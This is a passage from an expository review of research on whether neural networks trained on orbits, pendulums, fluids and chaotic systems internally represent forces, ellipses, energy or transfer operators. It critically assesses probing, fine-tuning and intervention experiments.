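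Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest one reason a network might fail this standard. They took networks that predicted legal moves well and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Training a network to predict next moves does little to make it distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. In the same way, training it to predict next positions does little to make it represent a planet's mass.

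They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a list of positions with ten force values and asked for the missing ones. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### How 7,000 bins distort space

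Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the network receives its coordinates. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. So at the start, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other.

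The network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned only a rough map of space. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its embeddings, the probe recovered the x and y coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit fell into four blurred clumps, one for each quarter of the circle. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", because a network without an accurate map of space can't compute the distance that Newton's law requires.

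They studied the problem further with a point moving back and forth like a mass on a spring. In small networks, the share of the coordinate's variation that the probe failed to explain followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Longer embeddings helped only up to about eight numbers. With 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed markedly as the dataset grew towards 100 million tokens, while cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

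The argument from the poor map is not conclusive, because the embeddings are only the network's input and later layers could compute a more accurate map from them. The network must represent position fairly precisely somewhere, or it could not predict the next position so well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form that their probe would miss.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates, so that it would not have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and with continuous coordinates nothing corrects them. Some of the simulated planets fell into the star, and others flew off to infinity. Bins limit the errors by forcing each prediction to one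 of a fixed set of values.

Adding random noise to the input positions during training solved this problem by teaching the network to predict well from slightly wrong positions. With moderate noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size Liu and colleagues tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than the best choice of bins when the training set was large, as in the original study.

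### Two past points or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates, probes did not find an accurate force in networks with a long context. They found one after Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions. The researchers tried this because Newton's equation of motion is local in time, meaning that, given the force, the next position depends only on the current and previous positions.

To see why, write r for the position and v and a for the planet's velocity and acceleration. Over a short interval Δt, the position one step ahead is approximately r + vΔt + ½aΔt², and the position one step back is approximately r − vΔt + ½aΔt². Adding the two removes the velocity, and rearranging gives

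rᵢ₊₁ = 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + Δt²a

Numerical analysts call this the Verlet method. The acceleration comes from Newton's law of gravitation. It points towards the star and has size GM/r², where M is the star's mass and r is now the distance to the star.

Liu and colleagues used units in which GM = 1, and a time step of 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is at (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). One step earlier, it was at (0.98007, −0.19867). The Verlet method predicts that it will next be at (0.97993, 0.19867), while the true position is (0.98007, 0.19867). The method multiplies the current position by 2 − GMΔt²/r³ and subtracts the previous one. This resembles the rule for predicting a spring from positions alone, except that the spring would become stiffer as the planet came closer to the star.

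Fitting an ellipse requires no force. If the star is at the origin, every point (x, y) on the orbit satisfies

r = p − eₓx − e_y y

where p sets the size of the ellipse and the vector (eₓ, e_y) points towards the planet's closest approach. The vector's length is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very elongated orbit. Three earlier positions are enough to find the three unknowns, and with more positions the best fit is a linear regression. To find the next position, one moves the planet along the ellipse until it has swept out the same area as in earlier intervals. On the circular orbit, this means going another 0.2 radians round the circle, which gives exactly (0.98007, 0.19867).

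Liu and colleagues tested for both methods with linear probes. They trained their networks on single planets with eccentricities of up to 0.8 and semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2. They probed for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, including a vector that equals (eₓ, e_y) in these units.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
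| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the force became steadily harder to decode as the context grew, and the ellipse became easier. Liu and colleagues call the short-context networks Newtonian and the long-context ones Keplerian. Both methods are familiar, the first as a numerical method and the second as an analytical solution fitted to data.

The Keplerian networks made the better forecasts, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the effect of noise. The Verlet method calculates the next position from the previous two. Independent errors in those two combine into an error about 2.2 times as large in the next, even if the force is exactly right. By contrast, a fit to a hundred points averages out much of the noise.

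The length of the time step matters as well. The most elongated of the small orbits in the training range has a semi-major axis of 0.5 and an eccentricity of 0.8. At its closest approach, the planet is 0.1 from the star and moves so fast that one step takes it from (0.1, 0) to about (−0.29, 0.29). The Verlet method puts it at (−3.51, 0.29), although this planet never gets further than 0.9 from the star. A two-position network that handled such orbits well would need a more elaborate method than one Verlet step, and a successful probe for the force does not identify that method.

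A similar calculation suggests that the network trained by Vafa and colleagues had little chance of learning a local rule. Over one week, Δt²a is about 0.0145 AU for the Earth, almost exactly the width of one bin, and about one twenty-seventh of a bin for Jupiter. Rounding the two earlier positions therefore hides most of gravity's effect on the next one. Six-month intervals cause the opposite problem, because the Earth goes halfway round the Sun in one step and Δt²a grows to nearly 10 AU. A network could still find the orbit by combining many rounded positions, so the data made the network more likely to learn a long-context method.

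Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks would make better predictions in situations unlike their training data, because they have learned the mechanism and not just the shape of the curve. This is doubtful for their own two-position networks. Every star in their data had the same mass, which can't be inferred from two positions alone, so these networks must store GM as a constant, just as the falling-ball rule has the Earth's gravity built in. If the star were twice as heavy, the Verlet method with the old constant would misplace a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 by about 0.039 at the next step, roughly 300 times its usual error.

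Three positions would be enough to estimate the star's mass, because the acceleration at the middle one can be calculated from them. An ellipse fit would also work for the heavier star, as long as the network measured the area swept per interval from the context. The ellipse fit would fail if a second planet disturbed the orbit or if the force did not follow an inverse-square law. Each method works under different conditions, and Liu and colleagues did not test their networks outside the range of the training data.

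In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu views the Keplerian networks more generously, comparing them to people, who can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. Liu suggests that more varied training might favour Newton's approach, since chaotic systems have no simple curve to continue. Liu also suggests restricting some attention heads to the recent past while others keep the full history.

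### Reading the force without retraining

Also in February 2026, a third group questioned the test that had started the dispute. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may destroy the information it is supposed to reveal. This group repeated the experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on orbits, and also fitted linear probes to its hidden states without changing the network. The table shows how well each approach recovered the force on 50 test sets unlike the training data.

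| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear network reading the unchanged network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The probe on the unchanged network did far better than the probe on the raw coordinates, so the network must have done much of the force calculation. In the early layers, only the small nonlinear network could recover the force well. The linear probe did best at the network's tenth block of layers. The later layers had largely made up for any flaws in the embeddings, which weakens the argument that a poor map of space rules out a force.

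Full fine-tuning changed the weights of the later blocks the most, by about 10 per cent. Among the units that changed most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the strongest ones with mass hardly changed. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions correlated at about −0.9 with the true force, as though the Sun were pushing the planet away.

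The group argues that fine-tuning erased the physics because its data were too narrow. The eight planets of the solar system all orbit the same star, so the network could ignore much of what it had learned about other systems. This may well explain the poor results on those planets, but not the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars. A fall of 0.15 in a correlation is also closer to a weakening than an erasure.

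The comparison between 0.91 and 0.05 is not entirely fair either. The group fitted its linear probe to 10,000 orbits similar to those in the original training set, but fine-tuned the network on the narrower data. Some of the difference may therefore come from the training examples rather than from changing the weights. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 orbits would help separate the two effects.

The group also used symbolic regression on the probe's output. The formula it selected contains a term proportional to 1/r², as Newton's law requires, but it adds a term built from sines and lacks the product of the two masses. It is closer to Newton's law than the five earlier formulas, but not close enough to say that the network revealed the law. Other candidates had no 1/r² term at all, and one consisted of three nested sines. The probe also did less well on some real planets, with a correlation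 of only about 0.4 for Venus and an average error of about 70 per cent for Uranus.

The results from the unchanged network fit well with those of Liu and colleagues. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83 at best, and their long-context networks reached about 0.9. These figures are not strictly comparable because the two sets of networks received different data in different forms. But in both cases, a network with a long context contained a fairly good, though imprecise, version of the force. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* says that without the right built-in assumptions, the underlying law is "impossible to learn". That may be true of an exact force in these networks, but they can learn an approximate one without a short context.

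This does not refute Vafa and colleagues, because they asked whether a network uses Newtonian quantities when it learns a new task, and a linear probe can't answer that. If the force was so easy to decode, fine-tuning could in principle have found it with a small adjustment, yet it arrived at something else. But fine-tuning updated every weight thousands of times, so the failure could come from the training procedure as much as from the network's original tendencies. Fine-tuning only the last layer worked better, which suggests that the procedure matters a good deal.

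### Is the force or the ellipse used?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor the third group tested how changing the force or the ellipse inside a network would affect its predicted orbit. Their probes show that these quantities can be decoded from the networks, but not that the networks use them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues for this distinction using experiments on vision networks that count objects.

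The difference matters especially for orbits because the candidate quantities are closely related. If the masses of the planet and star are fixed, the force depends only on the planet's position, so a network could produce it as a by-product of computing other functions of position. Probing an untrained network of the same shape would show how much of the 0.999 comes from training. A network that tracked a planet's position and velocity could also contain accurate ellipse parameters without using Kepler's method of fitting a curve, because position and velocity determine the ellipse in Newtonian mechanics.

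Interventions could distinguish between these possibilities. In a two-position network that uses the Verlet method, doubling the encoded force on the planet at (1, 0) should change the predicted x coordinate from 0.980 to 0.940. In a long-context network that continues an ellipse, rotating the encoded vector (eₓ, e_y) should make the predicted path bend towards a rotated ellipse. If the predictions hardly changed, the probes would have found information that the network encodes but doesn't use to make its predictions.

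*JEPA-Anything* (2026) adds more evidence of decodable structure. It describes a network trained on simulated positions and velocities without any physical labels. Some of the network's internal components oscillate at particular frequencies, and in one run these frequencies were proportional to the semi-major axis raised to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. However, any network that reproduces the timing of the orbits accurately should have frequencies that follow the law, whether or not it uses the law to make predictions.

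Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used the fine-tuning test again to check whether different training would make the force easier to learn. They kept the 7,000 bins and a long context, but used a smaller training set of 100,000 systems with one planet each. In one variant, they trained the network to predict changes in the planet's position relative to its star. They also trained it to predict how its own hidden state for a body would change as the body moved. Neither modification gave the network any information about forces.

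Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network, using 25 force values per orbit. In controlled comparisons, the additional goal helped networks learn the force, including its direction on orbits with a changed eccentricity or a star of a different mass. How much it helped depended on the task and on how the network represented positions. Because they retrained every weight, fine-tuning may have destroyed existing information here too. But the gains suggest that an additional goal, like a short context, can make a network more likely to learn the force.

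A graph network, which computes interactions between pairs of objects, has recovered the law of gravity from orbits when researchers built Newton's laws of motion into it. General-purpose transformers don't have those laws built in, and giving them a better force estimate may not improve their forecasts. Christou and colleagues found that long forecasts did not automatically become more reliable when a physical quantity read from the network, or its estimate of the acceleration at a given moment, became more accurate. In Liu and colleagues' work, the networks with the most accurate force estimates predicted orbits less well than those with the most accurate ellipse estimates.

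## Energy and other conserved quantities

The probes that found forces and ellipses in networks trained on orbits did not show whether the networks used them. The same question arises for energy, which a physicist might use to calculate a pendulum's speed from its height.

Probes can recover energy almost perfectly from several networks trained only to predict the next state. There is little evidence that these networks use energy, and there are good reasons to think they don't need to. However, the main experiment meant to show that they don't use it relies on a measure that would probably be close to zero whether or not they did.

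### Conserving energy without calculating it

Numerical analysts have long had methods that keep energy nearly constant without ever computing it. One of them is leapfrog, which is another way of writing the Verlet method for planets. The lecture notes *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) give it in three lines. If a(x) is the acceleration at position x, each step consists of:

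- v_half = v + ½Δt a(x)
- x_new = x + Δt v_half
- v_new = v_half + ½Δt a(x_new)

A mass of 1 on a frictionless spring with ω = 1, released from rest at x = 1, has an energy, ½v² + ½x², that starts at 0.5. With steps of 0.1, leapfrog keeps the energy between 0.49875 and 0.5 however long the calculation runs. Euler's method increases it by 1 per cent at every step, so after 1,000 steps, or about 16 oscillations, the energy is roughly 21,000 times its correct value.

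Leapfrog does so well because it conserves a slightly different quantity exactly. For this spring, that quantity is v² + (1 − Δt²/4)x², which is almost twice the true energy when the steps are short. Gauckler, Hairer and Lubich (2017) explain in *Dynamics, numerical analysis, and some geometry* that, in general, a leapfrog step is almost exactly the true motion of a slightly altered system, which has its own conserved energy. The original energy therefore stays nearly constant for a time that grows exponentially as the steps get shorter. This advantage disappears if the program varies the step size in the standard way.

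A network's forecasts could conserve energy well even if the network never calculates it. A network that receives the full state of a system doesn't need to calculate energy, because the state already determines what happens next. Energy alone isn't enough to predict the motion, since a pendulum can pass the same point with the same energy in either direction.

Energy may still be easy to decode. A hidden layer computes many nonlinear functions of the angle and velocity, and some combination of them can come close to the energy even in an untrained network. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched for conserved quantities in six untrained networks' responses to pendulum videos. The quantities found had correlations with energy ranging from 0.17 to 0.91.

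### Giving one pendulum another's energy

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, developed a test of whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can decode. For a pendulum's energy, it works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe for energy to the network's hidden states. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, define a direction û.
2. Choose two states at random, a target s and a donor s′, and record their hidden states, h(s) and h(s′).
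3. Overwrite the target's value along û with the donor's, leaving everything else alone. The new hidden state is h(s) + û[û·h(s′) − û·h(s)].
4. Let the remaining layers complete the prediction for one time step, and record the change Δg in a chosen output g.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and compute τ = corr(Δg, Δφ), where Δφ is the donor's energy minus the target's.

τ is close to 1 if the output rises in line with the donor's energy and close to 0 if the two have no linear relation. Liao and Cao use only one time step because errors that build up over a longer forecast would obscure the result.

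The test has two controls. One fits the probe to shuffled energy values, so its direction should be unrelated to energy. The other overwrites the value along a random direction. The result counts only if both controls give a τ near zero.

Liao and Cao calculated τ for a coordinate of the network's predicted next state and for the output of a readout, a small extra network that they trained to compute the conserved quantity, or something equivalent, from the frozen hidden states. For the pendulum, the readout gave the largest angle of the swing, which depends directly on the energy.

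| System and quantity | R² of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Particle attracted to a centre, angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Planet, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Wave, energy | 0.13 (0.99 in a network trained on energy) | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Liao and Cao used 512 fluid flows to test the deepest layer of Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained on such flows. The result for kinetic energy looks much like the pendulum's, although kinetic energy is only approximately conserved in these flows.

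Liao and Cao list an R² of 0.99 for the wave, but that figure comes from a network they trained to output the energy. In the network trained to predict the wave's next state, the probe for energy reached an R² of only 0.13. Energy was hardly decodable from that network, so the wave is not an example of a network containing energy without using it.

### What a τ of zero means

Liao and Cao conclude that the networks represent energy but do not use it to predict the next state, and that the same information is used once the objective rewards it. One objection is that a readout trained to output energy has to depend on energy. If the readout were the probe itself, overwriting the value along û would change its output by exactly the difference between the probe's energy estimates for the two states. With an accurate probe, τ would then have to be close to 1.

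Liao and Cao reply that the hidden states and the intervention are identical in both tests, so only the objective can explain the difference. That is true, but the new objective applies to the readout they added, not to the network that predicts the pendulum. The +0.97 is still a useful check that the intervention is large enough to affect something, but it isn't evidence of how the original network makes its predictions.

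Another objection is that a network may represent energy in several directions, so changing one leaves the others intact. Liao and Cao accept this and treat their high values of τ as lower bounds. When they widened the pendulum network's hidden layer from 16 units to 64, τ for an energy readout fell from 0.70 to 0.19, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. A stricter estimation method also reduced the pendulum's τ from +0.97 to +0.17.

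If τ can be this low for a readout that must depend on energy, the next state might also depend on energy even though its τ is near zero. To check this, Liao and Cao changed up to 16 directions of the pendulum network at once, and the effect was still no larger than for random directions. For Poseidon-B, they changed only one direction in a hidden state of 768 numbers, so redundant copies of the information remain a real possibility.

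The choice of velocity as the output is a more serious problem, because a pendulum has the same energy whether it swings left or right. If a network calculated speed from energy, giving it a higher energy would make the predicted velocity more positive for a swing to the right and more negative for a swing to the left. Over many pairs these changes would cancel, and τ would be near zero even though the network used energy in every prediction.

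τ would be near zero even if the researchers replaced the entire hidden state with the donor's. The network would then predict the donor's next state, but neither the angle nor the velocity in that state correlates linearly with energy when swings in both directions are equally common. A τ near zero therefore can't show that energy is unused.

The results for momentum point to the same problem. A wave's total momentum is a plain sum of velocities, so it does have a linear relation to the output, and its τ for the next state was −0.71. Liao and Cao treat such cases as confounded and write that the next-state result measures how much the quantity "already leaks into the output coordinates". If so, a value near zero for energy may reflect only the algebraic relation between energy and velocity. They also report a τ of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses joined by a spring, which is impossible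 for a correlation.

The energy of the predicted next state would be a better output to measure. If the intervention carried the donor's energy into the prediction, this output would rise with the donor's energy, and replacing the whole hidden state would give a τ near 1. Until someone runs this version of the experiment, the argument that next-state predictors don't use energy rests more on the example of leapfrog than on these values of τ.

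Liao and Cao also argue that their test can predict which networks will fail on new data. They examined twelve networks on a task with a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answers in training but not afterwards. The probe's R² for the relevant quantity was 1.00 in all twelve. For each network they calculated a gap, the τ for the readout minus the τ for the next state. Networks that relied on the shortcut had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on out-of-distribution data. The others had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Across the twelve networks, the gap and the accuracy correlated at +0.97.

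Six of the twelve networks failed to generalize despite a perfect probe, so a perfect probe can't be used to distinguish networks that will generalize from those that won't. The networks fall into two groups, so the high correlation mostly reflects the difference between them. The gap is also hard to interpret, because Liao and Cao take a large gap to mean that the pendulum network does not use energy, but in the shortcut task they take it to mean that the successful networks do use the relevant quantity.

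### Energy from pressure

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tried to extract a formula for energy from networks that model fluids. They trained several networks to predict the next state of simulated gases, then fitted a linear probe for internal energy, the energy of the gas's heat. They used symbolic regression to express the probe's output as a formula in the simulation's variables.

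For a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the search gave E ≈ 1.48P, where E is the internal energy per unit volume and P is the pressure. The correct formula is E = 1.5P. For the outer layers of a red supergiant star, it gave E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v is the speed towards or away from the star's centre. On simulations unlike the training data, the probe's correlation with the true energy was 0.83 for the gas layer and 0.91 for the star.

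These formulas are less of a discovery than they seem, because pressure was one of the networks' inputs. In the gas layer, the simulation defines internal energy as 1.5 times the pressure, so the probe only had to find pressure in the hidden states and add it up over the grid. This energy is also not conserved, since the gas constantly loses it by cooling. The network could predict the gas well by passing on the pressure, without representing energy as a separate quantity.

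Internò and colleagues compared their probe with a baseline fitted directly to the input data, which reached a correlation of only 0.32 for the gas layer. But a weighted sum of the inputs can give the current energy exactly, with a weight of 1.5 for each pressure and zero for everything else, so the poor result reflects how they fitted the baseline. It had a separate weight for each of tens of thousands of inputs, while the probe for the hidden states applied the same few weights at every grid point. Using shared weights on the raw inputs would have been a fairer comparison.

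The extra term for the star is also uncertain. Internò and colleagues describe it as a correction for kinetic energy and point out that it has the right units. But the probe's target was internal energy, which excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion. The term may come from a correlation between heat and motion in the star, or from an error in the probe.

They argue that energy becomes linearly decodable when a network predicts the system well, but their results for the star don't fully support this. A Fourier neural operator, which processes the data as a sum of waves, had a lower prediction error (0.05) than a U-Net, which shrinks the grid and then expands it again (0.09). Yet the energy probe's average error was 95 per cent for the Fourier neural operator and only 26 per cent for the U-Net. A network can apparently predict the star fairly well without making its energy easy to decode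 linearly.

In the third simulation, a supernova, all the networks predicted the next state poorly. The linear probe also failed, with an average error of 140 per cent, and symbolic regression returned a formula with no physical meaning. Fine-tuning the whole network to output energy reduced the average error to 18 per cent and gave a correlation of 0.71. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuning result might conclude that the network had already learned the supernova's energy before it was fine-tuned.

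Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the network about energy instead of revealing what it already contained. This is plausible, because the inputs included density, pressure and temperature, and fine-tuning supplied the correct energies. A good check would be to fine-tune an untrained network of the same design. If that network did equally well, the original training would have contributed nothing.

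The information may still have been present even though the probe failed to find it. The supernova's energy comes from a table of nuclear physics, so its relation to the other variables may be too nonlinear for a linear probe. A small nonlinear network reading the same hidden states did only slightly better, with an average error of about 125 per cent. Fine-tuning had failed to find a force that a probe could decode in the orbit network, but it succeeded for the supernova where the probe found nothing, so it can produce both false negatives and false positives.

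### Correcting the drift in a learned energy

Bao searched for conserved quantities in DreamerV3 without giving the search a definition of energy. DreamerV3 is a network that predicts video by updating a hidden state from one frame to the next. Bao trained three copies on 204 short videos of a simulated frictionless pendulum, without labels for its angle, velocity or energy. The network had to compute the velocity from several frames.

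Bao's candidates were polynomials of up to fourth degree in the 12 directions along which the hidden state varied most. Each candidate's score was its average variance within a video divided by its total variance, so a quantity that is constant within each video but differs between videos scores 0. The choice among the best-scoring candidates also depended on how well they matched the network's changes from one frame to the next.

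In all three trained networks, the search found a quantity that correlated with energy at about 0.97. The best untrained network was not far behind at 0.91, but results varied far less among the trained networks than among the untrained ones.

A comparison with a pendulum that has friction gives stronger evidence. Bao trained three more networks on a pendulum that lost 17 per cent of its energy in each swing. It always comes to rest, so it has no comparable conserved quantity. The search found none, and its best candidates scored above 0.98 on videos not used to fit them, compared with less than 0.013 for the frictionless pendulum. The search therefore does not find a conserved quantity in every network it examines.

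However, these tests gave the network a real frame at every step, so its hidden state could keep the energy constant just by following the real pendulum. When Bao let the network forecast without real frames, the energy-like quantity it had learned to encode drifted.

Bao then corrected this drift during the forecast. If z is the hidden state in the 12 chosen directions, C the recovered quantity and C₀ its starting value, the correction at each step is

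z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C/|∇C|²

The gradient ∇C points in the direction C rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At the strongest setting, α = 0.4, each step removes roughly 40 per cent of the deviation. This correction reduced the error over 50 frames by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 per cent in the three networks.

For comparison, Bao applied the same correction to 20 random polynomials in each network. Error rose by a median of 53.9 per cent, and only 7 of the 60 trials reduced it. All seven were in the same network, where the best random polynomial reduced error by 21.9 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the energy-like quantity. Bao has no explanation for this.

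The random polynomials are a weak comparison. Most of them should change as the pendulum swings, so holding them near their starting values pushes the hidden state off course. The energy-like quantity changes little, so correcting it requires only small adjustments. Correcting it could therefore work much better than correcting a random polynomial just because it changes the hidden state less.

That can't explain why the error fell in all three networks. But the gain was small, and Bao used the same 52 videos both to find the quantity and to measure the improvement. Testing the correction on new videos would show whether the benefit is real. Even a real benefit would show only that energy drift contributes to the network's errors, not that the network uses energy to make its predictions.

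### Building conservation into the network

Researchers can avoid the question of whether a network uses energy by designing it so that it must. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output a single number H for each position q and momentum p. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations, a 19th-century reformulation of Newton's mechanics:

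dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate of change of H is (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt). Substituting the two equations makes the terms cancel, so H stays constant whatever function the network has learned. Any drift in H comes from the numerical method that steps the motion forward.

On a frictionless spring, the Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one predicted the immediate rates of change equally well. Over longer forecasts, the Hamiltonian network's mean squared error in energy was about 450 times smaller. On measurements from a real pendulum, which has a little friction, its energy error was still much smaller, but its test error for the rates of change was nearly three times that of the ordinary network. Its design requires a conserved quantity, so the network can't represent friction unless someone adds it separately.

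The quantity the network conserves may also differ from the true energy. Training only adjusts the slopes of H, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in H. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) adds that ordinary networks tend to learn smooth functions and miss fine detail in the energy, which causes larger errors in the motion. It obtains more accurate forecasts by splitting the energy into terms for the interactions between parts of the system. Most Hamiltonian networks have modelled systems with few variables, although *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025) extends the approach to larger ones.

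Conservation may not be the main reason Hamiltonian neural networks do well. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compared them with ordinary networks that also predict rates of change. When the two kinds made equally accurate forecasts, they conserved the true energy equally well. Penalizing an ordinary network for departing from Hamilton's equations barely improved it.

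Many Hamiltonian networks have a simpler piece of physics built in, the rule that position changes only through velocity, so they only have to learn how the velocity changes. When Gruver and colleagues gave an ordinary network the same rule and let it learn the acceleration directly, most of the gap between it and the Hamiltonian networks closed, without any energy function. Hamiltonian networks kept a clear advantage on chains of pendulums described by their angles, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the one for acceleration. On systems with friction, the network that learned acceleration matched a Hamiltonian network with an added friction term while using a fraction of the parameters.

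## Forecasting chaotic systems the network has never seen

Researchers tested the networks trained on springs and planets only on more springs and planets. A network that must forecast a different system from the one it trained on can't rely on a stored equation of motion, because the equation has changed, so it has to infer from the context how the new system behaves. Anthony Bao, Jeffrey Lai and William Gilpin show in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* that small transformers can do this for chaotic systems. They argue that the networks collect statistics on which states follow which. This method uses no forces, energies or differential equations, but it is simple enough to carry out with pencil and paper.

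There is good evidence that the networks' forecasts behave as this method predicts. The evidence that the networks actually use it is much weaker, and a simpler method, copying a similar stretch of the context, could explain several of the same results.

### Chaos and hidden variables

In a chaotic system, small differences between two starting states grow exponentially, although the motion stays within bounds. Over a period called the Lyapunov time, a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. After ten Lyapunov times, an error of one part in a million has grown about 22,000-fold, to about 2 per cent. Exact forecasts soon become impossible, even with the right equations. But the system keeps returning to the same set of states, called its attractor, and over a long run it spends a predictable share of its time in each part of the attractor.

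Forecasters often see only one of a system's variables. The others affect how that variable changes, so its history contains information about them. For example, two successive positions of a mass on a spring are enough to work out its velocity. The mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this in 1981. If an attractor has dimension d, then 2d + 1 successive readings of almost any one variable distinguish every state on it from every other. Using a list of past readings in place of the full state is called delay embedding.

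### A forecast from counting

A transfer operator describes how a whole spread of possible states changes over time. Researchers usually approximate it with a table, dividing the possible states into regions and counting how often the system moves from each region to each other region. This is called Ulam's method.

Suppose the readings of one variable fall into three bins, low (L), middle (M) and high (H), and the context is

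L M H M L M H H M L L M

Counting each step from one reading to the next gives this table:

| From | To L | To M | To H |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| M | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. The latest reading is M, so the forecast for the next one is L or H, each with probability ½. Applying the table again gives the forecast for the reading after that. The probability of M is ½ × ¾ + ½ × ⅔, or about 71 per cent.

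Delay embedding gives a better forecast because including the previous reading shows whether the series is rising or falling. Both times that M came after L, the next reading was H, and both times that M came after H, the next reading was L. The latest two readings are L M, so a table of what follows each pair of readings predicts H with certainty.

Applying the single-reading table many times gives 28 per cent L, 41 per cent M and 31 per cent H from any starting point. These long-run shares are the invariant distribution, and the table's eigenvalues determine how quickly a forecast approaches it. One eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the invariant distribution. The other two are −0.71 and 0.29. The −0.71 comes from the series' tendency to alternate between the middle and the ends. This pattern shrinks to 71 per cent of its strength with each step. In a chaotic system, the largest eigenvalues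 after 1, ignoring sign, belong to the patterns that last longest, such as those that arise from regions the system seldom enters or leaves.

### Trained on one system, tested on another

Bao, Lai and Gilpin used two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. They took one variable of a simulated chaotic system, divided its range into 100 bins and trained a network to predict the next bin from up to 512 earlier ones. They then tested it, without retraining, on a new run of the same system and on a run of a different one. They tracked training for 100 randomly chosen pairs of systems, and used 500 pairs to measure how the error depended on the context length and on the difference between the two systems. The networks predicted the unfamiliar systems better than simple methods such as predicting the average.

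To test whether the networks use delay embedding, the researchers used Lorenz-96, a set of equations for any chosen number of variables arranged in a ring. They varied the number from 3 to 25 and showed the networks only one variable. They then measured how many past readings a transition table needed to match each network's predictions most closely. This effective memory grew in proportion to the dimension of the attractor, as Takens' theorem would suggest. The networks had trained on systems with three variables, and the input did not directly give the number of hidden variables.

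That result is based only on the networks' predictions. To study the networks' internal workings, Bao, Lai and Gilpin combined the attention weights from both layers into one matrix, which estimates how much each earlier reading influences each later position. The matrix's stable rank, roughly the number of independent patterns it contains, also rose with the attractor's dimension. This correlation is their only evidence from inside the networks. A more complicated series might produce more varied attention whatever method a network used, and the researchers did not change the attention to see how the forecasts would respond.

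Their evidence for the transfer operator comes from the networks' outputs. They collected contexts that ended in the same short sequence, sampled the networks' predictions for the next reading, and built a transition table from them. They compared this with a table counted from the full state of the system, including the variables the networks never saw. The leading eigenvalues and their associated patterns matched closely. The networks therefore capture the system's slow behaviour as well as its next step. But any sufficiently accurate forecaster, including a numerical solver with the right equations, would give a similar table, so the match can't show that the networks count transitions.

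The effect of context length is a further test. If a bin has come up N times in the context, an estimate of the probability p that a particular bin follows it has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. With m possible next bins, the expected error of that bin's row of the table is about (m − 1)/(2N). The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Since N is proportional to the context length C, the error should fall as 1/C. For a bin that the system occupies a tenth of the time, with three possible successors, the expected error is about 0.04 with 256 readings and 0.02 with 512.

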